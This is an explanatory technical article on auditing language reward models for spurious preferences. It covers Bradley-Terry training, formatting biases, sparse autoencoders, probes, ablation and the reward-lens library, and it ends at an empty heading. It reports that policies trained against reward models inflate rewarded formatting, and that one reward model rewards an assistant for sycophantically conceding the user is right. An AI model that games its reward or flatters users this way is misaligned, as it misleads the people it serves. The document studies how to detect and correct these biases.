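# Auditing Language Reward Models: Internal Features and Probes Compared with Input-Output Examples

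## What is a reward model, and what is a spurious preference?

A reward model is a language model trained to score text, usually a chatbot's response to a user's prompt. Developers use the scores to train a second language model, the one people will eventually use. The second model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns to score from people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Other language models increasingly supply some of those judgements.

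This saves a great deal of human labour, but the second model will tend to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not anybody wanted it. Researchers have found reward models that give extra credit for length, bold type and invented detail. Auditing a reward model means looking for such preferences, ideally before anyone uses it to train another model. An auditor can look inside the reward model, at the numbers it computes to produce a score, or can work from outside, choosing responses and observing their scores.

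### From language model to score

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, which changes from layer to layer. After the last layer, an ordinary language model multiplies this vector by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers determine which token comes next.

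A reward model has no use for a next token, so its builders remove the matrix. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT: they took a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, stripped off the unembedding and trained the rest to output a single number. What replaces the matrix is the reward head, a weight vector $w$ as long as the hidden state. In the default design, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, the model reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together, and the head acts on the hidden state $h$ at the last token:

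$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

(Some implementations add a constant.) Anything about a response that affects its score must therefore change that one vector's component along $w$. Reward models that write out a verdict in words have no scalar head. To train against such a model, developers use the probability of the verdict token as the reward, as *RRC* (2026) describes.

The training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. To learn from pairs, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^r$, and the probability depends only on a difference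 of scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the same question scores of 16 and 14. The difference is 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a labeller would pick the first answer 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if the labeller did pick the first answer and 2.13 if they picked the second. Scores of 2 and 0, or of 36 and 34, would give the same prediction and the same loss. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for the next would not change the loss either. A score of 16 for a poem and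 14 for an answer to a tax question therefore doesn't show which response is better. Since the loss doesn't determine a zero point, OpenAI's team had to set one themselves, by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Real scores look just as arbitrary. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports scores for 19,270 responses from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model. The median was 14.56, and the middle 90% ran from −4.61 to 36.00. Of the 3,854 prompts, each with five responses, 444 had at least one exact tie, because the model ran in bfloat16, a coarse number format. Near the median, neighbouring bfloat16 values are a sixteenth apart, so rounding can hide a very small preference in any single pair, and the preference may show up only in an average over many pairs.

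### What makes a preference spurious

An attribute is a property of a text that someone can describe in words and judge present or absent. A reward model "prefers" an attribute if its presence tends to raise the score. A spurious preference, or bias, is a consistent preference for an attribute that people do not want rewarded, so a single scoring error does not count as one.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure spurious preferences using pairs of responses edited to differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version that has it higher on average, but a judge picks that version less than half the time. The judge is a strong language model that stands in for what people want.

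The condition on the judge is needed because many preferences are fine. Readers of a how-to guide, for example, may want a numbered list. But this condition is also the less reliable half of the definition. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in about 50,000 comparisons that human users had voted on. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the others, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. People may like formatting a little, or they may like good answers that happen to be formatted, and these counts can't separate the two. In comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, the gap for bold was far wider, at 42.8% against 16.8%. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs that differed only in bold type, it chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. A judge with this preference would not flag the same preference in a reward model as a bias.

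### How a bias gets in, and what training does with it

The Bradley-Terry loss does not take into account why a labeller chose one response over the other. If chosen responses contain more bold text than rejected ones, adding some reward for bold text lowers the loss, so training will tend to teach the reward model to do this.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much imbalance it takes to create a preference for a format. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated several responses to each prompt. They kept pairs with clearly different ratings and deleted every sample that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of biased pairs, in which the rejected response was the chosen one with the format removed. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in the format. A model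 with no preference would score the formatted version higher half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With a base set of roughly 70,000 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. For lists, a fifth of that number caused most of the bias. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that deleting all the bold samples does not fully remove the bias. That may be right, but with 200 pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors above an even split.

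The two responses in each injected pair differ only in format, so format is all the model can learn from them. In ordinary data, a bold response also differs from its rival in many other ways, so ordinary data probably needs a larger imbalance to teach the same preference, though perhaps not a very large one. In a public collection of 700,000 preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues also examined, bold text appears in only 2.4% of preferred responses and 1.7% of the rest. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on that collection, favoured the bold version in 95.5% of test pairs.

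Training a language model against the reward then makes the problem worse. The usual objective is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it is the same whether the model moves that far by giving better answers or by adding more asterisks, and adding asterisks is much easier.

Zhang and colleagues tried several training methods. In the simplest, Llama-3-8B wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the language model to favour the best over the worst. The share of responses with bold text and lists rose under all four reward models they tried, including the one with no injected bias. They then switched to a starting model that used less formatting and compared this one-off method with two online methods,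 in which the language model keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score: iterative DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Both produced more formatting than the one-off method. Iterative DPO matched the one-off method after a single round, which used a third of the prompts. This is roughly what one should expect, since each round makes the rewarded format more common in the responses used in the next round.

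### The model most of the audits examine

Much of the auditing work concerns one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and released the weights. They used the plain architecture described above and only the Bradley-Terry loss. They focused on the data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million with a mixture of human annotators, language models and earlier reward models.

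Its standing rests largely on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark with six domains in which a reward model has to score good responses above several bad ones. Skywork's model scores 84.1 and ranked first in February 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. By June it had slipped slightly. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as the best reward model with a scalar output, but reports 85.0 for its own system, a general-purpose language model that consults rubrics and runs checks before giving a verdict. That comparison omits another, experimental model in the Skywork series, for which Liu and colleagues report 86.5. Researchers still compare their results with Skywork's, as in *Patterning in Practice*, a September 2026 paper on removing biases from reward models.

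It also looks unusually resistant to style. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the better and the worse response independently of their content, the model's accuracy falls from 97.0% on the easy pairs to 86.5% on the hard ones. The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter competitor, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, falls from 92.1% to 54.0%. If this model has a bias, then careful data work and a good benchmark score were not enough to rule it out.

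Chen and colleagues tested how well various models rank responses by how closely they follow instructions. Skywork's rankings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.52 for their own system. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes something closer to a spurious preference. The test used 291 comparisons between a response written with the help of stored notes about the user and one written without them. When the notes were in its input, the Skywork model picked the response that drew on them 81.1% of the time, while human annotators did so 45.0% of the time. The model's figure dropped to 19.6% when the notes were removed from its input. The responses were the same in both cases, so the notes in the input caused the preference.

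### Discovery, confirmation and correction

Discovery means finding a bias that no one has named, confirmation means testing for one that someone already suspects, and correction means removing it. A method can be very good at one of these tasks and useless for another. Testing for bold text and emojis, for example, would not have revealed the preference for stored notes.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, did confirmation and correction. They began with a list of seven formats and measured the preference for each, so they could not have discovered a preference for an attribute outside the list. They then tried to remove two of the preferences. Deleting every training pair that contained bold text or lists brought both win rates close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model. Splitting the reward during training into a quality part and a format part, so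 that the format part could absorb the bias, reduced the bias about as much and barely lowered accuracy.

The two kinds of audit also need different access. An internal audit requires the model's weights and the activations it computes on each text. An auditor can then use a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions) or a linear probe (a single direction found from labelled examples), and can check how any direction in the final hidden state aligns with the reward head. An external audit requires only the ability to submit a prompt and a response and see the score. Wang and colleagues' search needs only this, so it would work equally well on a reward model that a company makes available only through an interface. An auditor can do both kinds of audit on a model with open weights, such as Skywork's, and a developer can do both on its own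 model.

Correcting a spurious preference usually means changing the reward model, which requires access to its weights. Attributes that a program can count, such as length, are an exception. Anyone who receives the scores can subtract a penalty for length, and some developers do.

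## How are activations turned into evidence about preferences?

In a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters, the reward head acts on an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. An auditor learns almost nothing from reading them one at a time, because a single coordinate usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers instead look for directions, which are combinations of coordinates along which the activation moves when a text becomes, for example, longer or more hesitant. The idea that attributes correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and all the methods below rely on it to some degree.

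Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes both find directions in a reward model's activations that correspond to attributes of the text. But a reward model can represent an attribute clearly without using it to compute the score, so the auditor still has to show that the reward depends on it.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of $M$ activities $f_1, \dots, f_M$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from the list. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write the popular TopK version like this:

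$$f = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}),\, k\big), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest activities and zeroes the rest. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, usually scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

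$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

over a large collection of texts. Other SAEs have no fixed $k$. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities, which also pushes most of them to zero.

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has coordinates. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 features per coordinate and sets $k$ to 3/64 of the activation's length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, that means 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. With so many features available but so few active, the most accurate way to rebuild activations is often to give each recurring property its own direction. This is the reason to hope that features mean something. But the loss measures only how accurately activations are rebuilt, and many features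 mean nothing that a person can name.

### Splitting the reward at the last layer

Suppose the SAE works on the vector that goes straight into the reward head. Call the part it fails to rebuild $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. Then $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$ exactly, and since the reward is $r = w \cdot h + c$, where $c$ is the head's constant if it has one,

$$r = \sum_{i} f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; (w \cdot b + c) \;+\; w \cdot \varepsilon$$

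So each feature contributes its activity times the dot product of its direction with the reward head. The dot product is the same for every text, and an auditor can compute all 65,536 of them from the weights without running the model. Beigi and colleagues call the list of contributions a scorecard. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels. To get their difference in reward, an auditor multiplies each feature's difference in activity by its dot product, sums the results, and adds any contribution from the errors.

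A large dot product is not yet a finding. The feature may almost never be active, or it may stand for something people want, like staying on topic. To separate suspicious features from merely important ones, Beigi and colleagues start from a small set of responses known to get high rewards for bad reasons. They average each feature's contribution over this set and compare it with the feature's mean and standard deviation on ordinary text. A feature whose contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its ordinary mean gets flagged. (The reward model they dissect is one that they first reconstructed from a chatbot's behaviour before and after RLHF, so their scorecard describes the reconstruction.)

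The term $w \cdot \varepsilon$ usually gets too little attention. The training loss penalises errors in all 4,096 directions equally, but only errors along $w$ change the score, and even a small one can be larger than the preference under study. Beigi and colleagues add a second term to the loss, $\lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat h)^2$, which penalises errors along the reward head more heavily.

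Activations may also be hardest to rebuild from features in late layers, where a feature's effect on the reward is easiest to calculate. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained SAEs at six depths of a reward model based on GPT-J, an older language model with about 6 billion parameters. The deepest SAE, at layer 20, had very large rebuilding errors. Riggs suggested that late activations, especially in a reward model, might not be sparse sums of features.

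Zhang, Shi and colleagues avoid the error term by building a different kind of reward model. They train an SAE halfway up a Llama-3 model, discard the decoder and the model's upper half, and attach a reward head directly to the feature activations. The reward is then exactly $\sum_i w_i f_i$, so every score splits into feature contributions with no remainder. They train the lower layers and the head on ordinary preference pairs, keeping the encoder frozen. This produces a new reward model that is easier to audit, but it doesn't help audit an existing one.

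Llama-style models normalise the activation just before the head, roughly by dividing it by its size. The split of the reward into feature contributions is exact for an SAE trained on the normalised activations. With an SAE trained on the unnormalised activations, removing one feature changes the divisor and so rescales the contributions of all the others.

### Earlier layers: estimate first, then ablate

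Many features of interest sit in earlier layers and on tokens other than the last one. The dot product with $w$ is not informative there, because later layers can amplify the activation, reverse it or leave it unused. For example, a feature in layer 12 may matter only because it changes which tokens layer 20 attends to.

What the auditor wants to know is how the reward would change without the feature. Ablation measures this directly: set the feature's activity to zero, leave everything else in that layer alone, run the rest of the model and record

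$$\Delta_i = r(\text{with } f_i = 0) - r$$

To ablate a feature, the auditor subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the real activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove the reconstruction error, mixing the error's effect with the feature's. A feature that lowers the reward has a positive $\Delta_i$. For instance, when Riggs and Brinkmann ablated a feature that is active on "I don't know", the reward of one response rose from 4.79 to 6.02.

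Each ablation takes a run of the model, and Riggs and Brinkmann had about 32,000 features per layer. Attribution patching gets an estimate for all of them at once by treating the reward as a straight line in each activity:

$$\Delta_i \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial f_i} \;=\; -f_i\,(\nabla_h r \cdot d_i)$$

Attribution patching uses one backward pass through the model to compute the gradient $\nabla_h r$, then one dot product per feature to estimate how setting that feature to zero would change the reward. (It is called "patching" because researchers originally swapped in an activation from a second text instead of a zero.) At the last layer, the gradient is $w$, so the estimate is $-f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, which is the scorecard entry with its sign reversed. The estimate is exact at that layer but only approximate at earlier ones.

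Gradient estimates of a feature's effect go wrong because the gradient is the slope at the feature's current activity, while ablation moves that activity all the way to zero. Attention is a common source of this error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an attention weight $\alpha$ close to zero becomes large only once the underlying attention score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001. The slope at the starting point is almost zero, so the estimate does not reflect a jump further along.

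Measuring the slope at several points partly solves this problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this for SAE features using integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient over intermediate values between the feature's activity and zero, using ten steps in that paper, and multiplies the average by the full change in activity. This takes several times as much computation as a single gradient, but far less than thousands of ablations.

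Riggs and Brinkmann combined gradients with ablation in what is probably the natural way. They took the 2,000 human-labelled pairs on which the model's scores for the two responses differed most, ranked all 32,000 features by integrated gradients with four steps, and ablated the top 300 one at a time. They estimated that this reduced the computation about a hundredfold. The ablations correct the estimate for any shortlisted feature whose effect the gradients overstated, but they can't recover features left off the shortlist because the gradients understated their effects.

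For connections between components of a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for SAE features in a very small model, except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. Integrated gradients fixed much of that problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors have a pattern. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and on a single prompt most errors had the same sign. The paper's method therefore uses part of the budget of exact measurements on a representative sample, then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error in that sample. On one 9-billion-parameter model, this cut the average error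 by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the components with the largest estimates. All of these tests used models that predict words, and only Marks and colleagues' involved SAE features. With little extra computation, a reward-model auditor could use a similar check, ablating a few dozen features from outside the top 300 to see how much the shortlist is missing.

### Probes and null-space projection

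To build a probe, an auditor starts with an attribute. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use the difference-of-means method. For hedging, they take a question and write the same answer twice, once as "The answer is…" and once with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. They do this for 500 questions or so per dataset, record the activation at the last token of the final layer, and average each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

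$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average over texts that have the attribute, and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average over texts that don't. This method requires no training or tuning.

To remove the attribute's influence, they project it out of every activation before the reward head sees it:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

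With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $p$. Smaller values remove only part of it, and larger ones overshoot and leave some of it with the sign reversed. Multiplying by the reward head shows what this does to the score:

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The correction is the product of how far the text's activation lies along the probe direction and how strongly the head weights that direction. If $w \cdot p$ is zero, nulling the probe changes no score, even if it detects hedging perfectly, because the reward doesn't depend on that direction. For a probe at the final layer, projecting every activation is equivalent to replacing the head $w$ once with $w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$, which adds no computation at run time.

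The two group averages differ only along $p$ by construction, so setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the average reward gap between the groups exactly, whatever the reward head. Closing the gap on the texts used to build the probe therefore doesn't show that the method works, and the test has to use new texts. The probe also picks up anything else that separates the groups. If the long answers in a length probe were also more often correct, nulling the probe would remove some of the reward for correctness. Fein and colleagues guard against this by using a correct answer on both sides of each pair, once concise and once padded out.

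Some attributes need more than one direction. For an answer's position in a list of four options, Fein and colleagues compute a probe for each position, make the probes perpendicular to one another with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, and remove them all. To check whether one direction is enough for an attribute like length, they train a classifier on activations to distinguish the two groups, project out the direction it uses, and measure how well the groups still separate. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, separation for length fell from 0.999 to 0.587, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a much smaller model in the same series, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model must encode length in several directions, and a single projection would leave much of it in place.

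### Why ablating a feature and projecting out its direction can disagree

Ablation and projection are the same operation when all the features are perpendicular, but they differ when the features aren't, as a small example shows.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the reward head is $w = (2, -1)$. An SAE has two features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and it reconstructs activations perfectly with no constant term. The dot products with the reward head are $w \cdot d_1 = 2$ and $w \cdot d_2 = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so both features raise the reward, the first by five times as much per unit of activity. The two features' activities are 1.0 and 0.5 in response A, and 0.4 and 2.0 in response B.

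| | Response A | Response B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Contribution of feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reward | 2.2 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Reward after ablating feature 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reward after projecting out $(1, 0)$ | −0.4 | −1.6 | +1.2 |

A wins by 0.6. Ablating feature 1 removes the first row, and B then wins by 0.6. An auditor would conclude that A's win depended on feature 1.

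We can instead project out feature 1's direction, $(1, 0)$. The activations are $h_A = 1.0\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.3, 0.4)$ and $h_B = 0.4\,d_1 + 2.0\,d_2 = (1.6, 1.6)$. Although feature 1 is more active in A, B lies further along this direction because feature 2 points partly the same way and is much more active in B. The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1.6)$. These score −0.4 and −1.6, so A's lead doubles to 1.2.

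Both calculations are correct. Ablation removes the amount of feature 1 that the SAE assigned to each response, so it depends on how the SAE divided up the activation. Projection removes everything that lies along the direction, regardless of which feature it came from. In this example, projection changes feature 2's effect on the reward from +0.4 to −0.8 per unit.

Real features tend to overlap much less than the two directions in this example, whose overlap of 0.6 was chosen to keep the numbers simple. When Riggs and Brinkmann looked for neighbours of a feature that is active on repeated text, the fifth closest had an overlap of only 0.14. But 65,536 directions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and with up to 192 features active at once, small overlaps can add up. An auditor who finds a bias by ablating a feature and then corrects it by projecting out the feature's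 direction should measure the preference again afterwards, because the projection isn't simply a permanent version of the ablation.

### Naming the attribute before or after

The practical difference between probes and SAEs is when somebody has to name the attribute. With a probe, this happens before training. To build one for hedging, for example, somebody has to suspect hedging and then write or collect examples with and without it. Marks and colleagues' main argument for SAEs is that supervised methods need a starting hypothesis, which makes them a poor fit for mechanisms nobody anticipated. A probe is therefore suited to confirming a suspected attribute and, through projection, correcting for it, but not to discovering new ones.

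An SAE can be trained without a hypothesis about what to look for, but it yields tens of thousands of numbered directions that somebody then has to interpret. The usual method is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Zhang, Shi and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. Feature 58353 in their model, for example, got the label "calculations and programming", based on passages about molar masses, reusable code and a limit in algebra. GPT-4o's explanation also mentions "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", so the label makes the feature look more uniform than it is. Many features got no label because they were active too rarely.

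A feature's label also describes only when the feature is active. Auditors need the feature's weight or an ablation to tell whether it raises or lowers the reward, and they cannot determine from activations whether people would object to that effect.

A probe requires running the model on a few hundred labelled pairs, and each new attribute needs its own pairs. Training an SAE on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 24 hours on a single high-end GPU, according to the documentation of *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of work. The resulting dictionary can then be used for every attribute it contains. An SAE can also help confirm a hypothesis. Riggs reported that features relevant to the reward were easy to find for anyone who already had a hypothesis, but much harder to find without one.

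### The reward-lens library

Most software for looking inside language models assumes that the model outputs word probabilities, so it fails on reward models. In April 2026, Nadaf released *reward-lens*, an open-source library that adapts the standard tools to the reward head (Nadaf, 2026). It works with most open-weight reward models that have a linear head, and includes difference-of-means directions, which Nadaf calls concept vectors, and an SAE trainer that ranks features by $w \cdot d_i$.

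It also includes three tools that don't need a dictionary or labelled examples. The "reward lens" computes the dot product of $w$ with the last token's activation after each layer, to show at which layer the preferred response starts to score higher. Component attribution splits the final reward into contributions from each block. Each layer adds two vectors to the running activation, one from its attention block and one from its feed-forward block (MLP), so the reward of a 32-layer model is, apart from the normalisation, the sum of 64 block contributions and one from the input. Activation patching replaces one block's output on the preferred response with its output on the other response, runs the rest of the model and records the change in reward.

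Nadaf validated the library on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an older model related to the Skywork model described above, and on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. Each test used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. ArmoRM is an awkward case because it has 19 reward heads and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. The library uses the average of the 19 heads as its $w$, a direction the model itself never uses.

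In the Skywork model, the preferred response's lead reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers on average, for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through and varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf interprets the Skywork result as evidence of a single preference mechanism near the output. That interpretation may be too strong, because $w$ was trained to fit only the last layer, and earlier layers could hold the same preference along a different direction that the reward lens can't detect.

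Component attribution gave similar results. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

Nadaf's lead result is that the components that contribute most to the reward are not the ones whose replacement (patching) changes it most. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last MLP contributed 5.60 to the reward, more than any other component, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf concludes that attribution is fine for exploring but that causal claims need patching.

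The advice is sound, but the evidence for it is limited. This test used three pairs per model, one for each of three categories, rather than the 695 pairs, and two of the six correlations were slightly positive.

Nadaf suggests that late components are replaceable because parallel paths compensate for them, but nothing comes after the last MLP that could compensate. A simpler explanation is the patching routine, which copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the preferred response's last token, which is the only token the reward head acts on, so replacing the last MLP can't change the score. In the first layer, the routine overwrites the beginning of one response with activations from a different one, whether or not the words match. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap between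 preferred and rejected responses in that category, which suggests that the replacement garbled the text and did much more than swap a good answer for a worse one. The low correlations may therefore be due to the routine as much as to any failure of attribution.

The concept vectors have a related weakness. Nadaf built six of them for the Skywork model, added each to the activation in varying amounts, and found that the reward rose linearly, by 1.002 per unit for agreement and 0.711 for hedging. By default the library does this at the final layer, where the algebra predicts a straight line for any direction, apart from a small bend due to the normalisation. The slope should then be proportional to the direction's alignment with $w$, and the ratio of the two is indeed between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts. The intervention therefore provides almost no information beyond the dot product.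 Confidence and hedging are also close to opposites, yet both align positively with the reward, at 0.261 and 0.245. The most likely reason is that the example pairs also differed in something else that the model rewards, which then became part of all six directions.

Nadaf has not yet run the SAE analysis on either model and lists it as the next experiment, so it is not yet known whether a few features account for most of the reward or thousands each contribute a little. If a few account for most of it, an auditor could read the important part of a scorecard in an afternoon.

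## What have sparse autoencoders found inside reward models?

Other researchers have trained SAEs on different reward models. Most of the features they describe represent behaviour that people want rewarded, such as declining to help with fraud, or penalised, such as insulting the user. The clearest examples of unwanted preferences are in the first study, a July 2024 post by Riggs and Brinkmann about a reward model based on GPT-J. Later studies used newer models and larger tests, but nearly all of them looked for features that matched an attribute chosen in advance, such as safety or formatting.

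### The 2023 origin

The idea began with language models trained on feedback, rather than reward models. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) examined how closely the preferences in such a model's activations matched the feedback it had received.

To check this, they used a reward they knew exactly. VADER is a list of words that people rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). They trained three small language models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews with highly rated words. They then trained SAEs on the five feed-forward blocks that had changed most, and a probe to predict each word's rating from the SAEs' output. The probe got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but it was much worse at ranking words. The rank correlation between predicted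 and true ratings never exceeded 0.093, and in one model the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", which is rated 2.7.

They also asked GPT-4 which features seemed relevant to sentiment, ablated those, and measured the reward of the text the models then wrote. The reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not fall in the third. The team had chosen the reward themselves, so there was nothing unwanted to discover. But researchers who later studied reward models followed much the same steps. They trained an SAE, had somebody describe the features, and changed a few of them to see what happened to the reward.

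### Five preferences in a GPT-J reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann's model was trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, about 160,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. They trained their SAEs on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 and shortlisted features using the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reward. Riggs then read the passages on which a feature made the most difference, guessed what it stood for, and wrote short prompts and responses to test the guess. Many features seemed to represent qualities a reward model ought to detect, such as staying on topic and correct grammar. Five groups of features led to more interesting tests.

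The first is the "I don't know" feature, whose ablation added 1.23 to one response's reward in the example above. The reward of the rejected response in that pair didn't change, because the feature wasn't active there. Riggs then wrote a prompt for which "I don't know" was the intended answer. That answer scored −7.19, lower than both the statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke.

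An effect of 1.23 from one feature is large for this model. On the pairs it learned from, the average gap between the preferred and the rejected response was only 1.36. (Riggs picked the example from the responses that the ablation affected most, so the typical effect must be smaller.)

The model also penalises web addresses. The SAE has several features for them, including one for the "://" after "https" and one for the slash after ".com", and these features point in similar directions. In Riggs's test, responses with made-up URLs scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris.

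Another feature lowers the reward when the assistant repeats earlier text. Over five questions and four paraphrases, ablating it had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and no effect on unrelated responses. Most people dislike repetition, so this penalty is mostly fine, but it causes errors when the user asks for repetition. In one test, the response that followed the user's request got the lowest reward of four acceptable responses.

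The other two groups of features raise the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score, even though the assistant is thanking itself. Four features contribute: one for "Thank you!", two for parts of "No problem!" when it follows a thank-you, and one for the punctuation after "thank you". The last group is active on phrases like "You're right" and "I stand corrected". A response in which the assistant says it is wrong and the user is right got a much higher reward than a plain correct answer. The same happened with questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

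The penalty for URLs and the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" are discoveries, because they came out of the feature ranking and Riggs had no prior reason to test for them. The bonus for giving in to the user is closer to confirmation, because people already suspected models trained on human feedback of sycophancy, and Riggs names it at the start of the post as something a reward model shouldn't reward. No judge rated the test responses, so the evidence that these preferences are unwanted is Riggs's opinion. That is probably enough for the "Thank you. No problem!" bonus, which rewards an assistant for thanking itself.

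### What the features left unexplained

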